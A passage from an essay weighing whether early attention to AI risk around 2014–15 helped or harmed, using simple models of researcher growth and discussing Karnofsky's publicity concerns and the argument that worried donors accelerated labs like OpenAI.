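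- **Crowding, 10:** the late problem would receive ten times as much work in total, so an extra year would add less to it.

The product is 3.3, so work aimed at early arrival was about three times as valuable as work aimed at late arrival, even though early arrival was less likely. Cotton-Barratt's growth model gave the opposite result, with work aimed at late arrival about 1.5 times as valuable, mostly because it would attract more work. The individual guesses varied so much that the product is about 0.1 using the lowest guess for each of the three ratios and about 150 using the highest. Cotton-Barratt did not take the outputs at face value, and mainly concluded that neither kind of work was better by several orders of magnitude.

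The logarithm can be used to value the 133 extra researcher-years. If people need a solution after 1,000 researcher-years of other work, the extra years improve the odds by an amount proportional to ln(1,133 ÷ 1,000), or 0.125. The field in the worked example would pass that total at about its 2026 size. If people don't need a solution until the other work reaches 10,000 researcher-years, around the mid-2030s at 25% growth, the figure is 0.013. The early work is therefore worth over nine times as much if dangerous AI comes at the earlier point.

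In 2014 Ord relied on FHI's survey of AI experts, so he expected to have decades to build up the field before most of the direct work would be done. His later essay *Broad Timelines* argues that nobody knows when AI will transform the world and that plans should reflect this. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* concludes that funders should probably be spending more now. The case for having done direct work early is stronger now than it looked in 2014, because transformative AI is expected sooner.

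That work was useful only if it addressed the right systems. Few of FLI's grants involved deep learning, but the most capable systems so far have been neural networks, so the early work that used them has remained more useful. The nearsightedness Ord described probably reduced the value of a good part of the early research.

### The case that the attention did harm

All of this assumes that attention to AI risk was good, or at worst useless, but Karnofsky thought it had already done some damage by 2016. In a post for Open Philanthropy, he wrote that efforts to raise the profile of AI risk had contributed to inaccurate press coverage. Such coverage could lead to premature regulation, which might slow useful technology or drive research abroad. AI researchers who opposed the regulation might then become hostile to any discussion of the risks.

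Coverage could also mislead in the other direction. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, the blogger henryaj recalls that Dylan Matthews of Vox attended a 2015 effective altruism conference where many people talked about AI catastrophe, and that Matthews has since lamented how wrong he got the subject.

Karnofsky replied that the publicity had already happened, so a funder that stayed away could not prevent bad regulation. It could, however, pay for careful analysis of when governments should act, even if the analysts concluded that governments should do nothing for the foreseeable future. He also wanted funders to stay in close contact with leading AI researchers and to be open about the benefits of AI. His fear about hostility does not seem to have come true, at least in the years that followed. Krueger remembered open hostility before 2016 and polite indifference afterwards.

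The more serious charge is that concern about AI helped create new AI companies. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* argues that worried donors gave money to people they trusted to solve the problem, and that the money made it worse. Another well-funded laboratory gives its rivals a reason to hurry, and none of them can easily slow down alone. Musk said in 2026 that his support for OpenAI might have sped up the race.

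The delay model can include this harm. For safety, the relevant measure is the field's size when AI reaches a dangerous level, rather than its size in a particular year. If the events brought the field forward by d years and AI forward by a years, the useful head start is d − a years. With the field two years ahead and AI one year ahead, the events account for 20% of the researchers available at that point, rather than the 36% they would account for if AI had not been brought forward. If the events instead brought AI forward by three years, the field would be a fifth smaller at that point than it would have been without them.

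One reply is that the companies would have built much the same systems anyway. *The AI people have been right a lot* includes this argument and applies it to safety too. It says that customers dislike a black box, so companies would have studied how their models work even without a safety movement. If this is right, the movement deserves little blame or credit.

The events may have affected safety research more than AI development, though. AI safety was a tiny field in mid-2014, so a book and a few million dollars could change it a great deal. The large technology companies were already spending far more on AI and had commercial reasons to continue. Faster AI progress also helped safety in one way, by giving researchers capable systems to study sooner.

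OpenAI is the hardest case for this defence, because it released ChatGPT, which set off the race of the following years. It is uncertain how much the 2014–15 events contributed to OpenAI's founding. If they contributed a lot, the estimate of the catch-up also changes, because without them ChatGPT or something like it would have arrived later, and so would the people it drew into AI safety.
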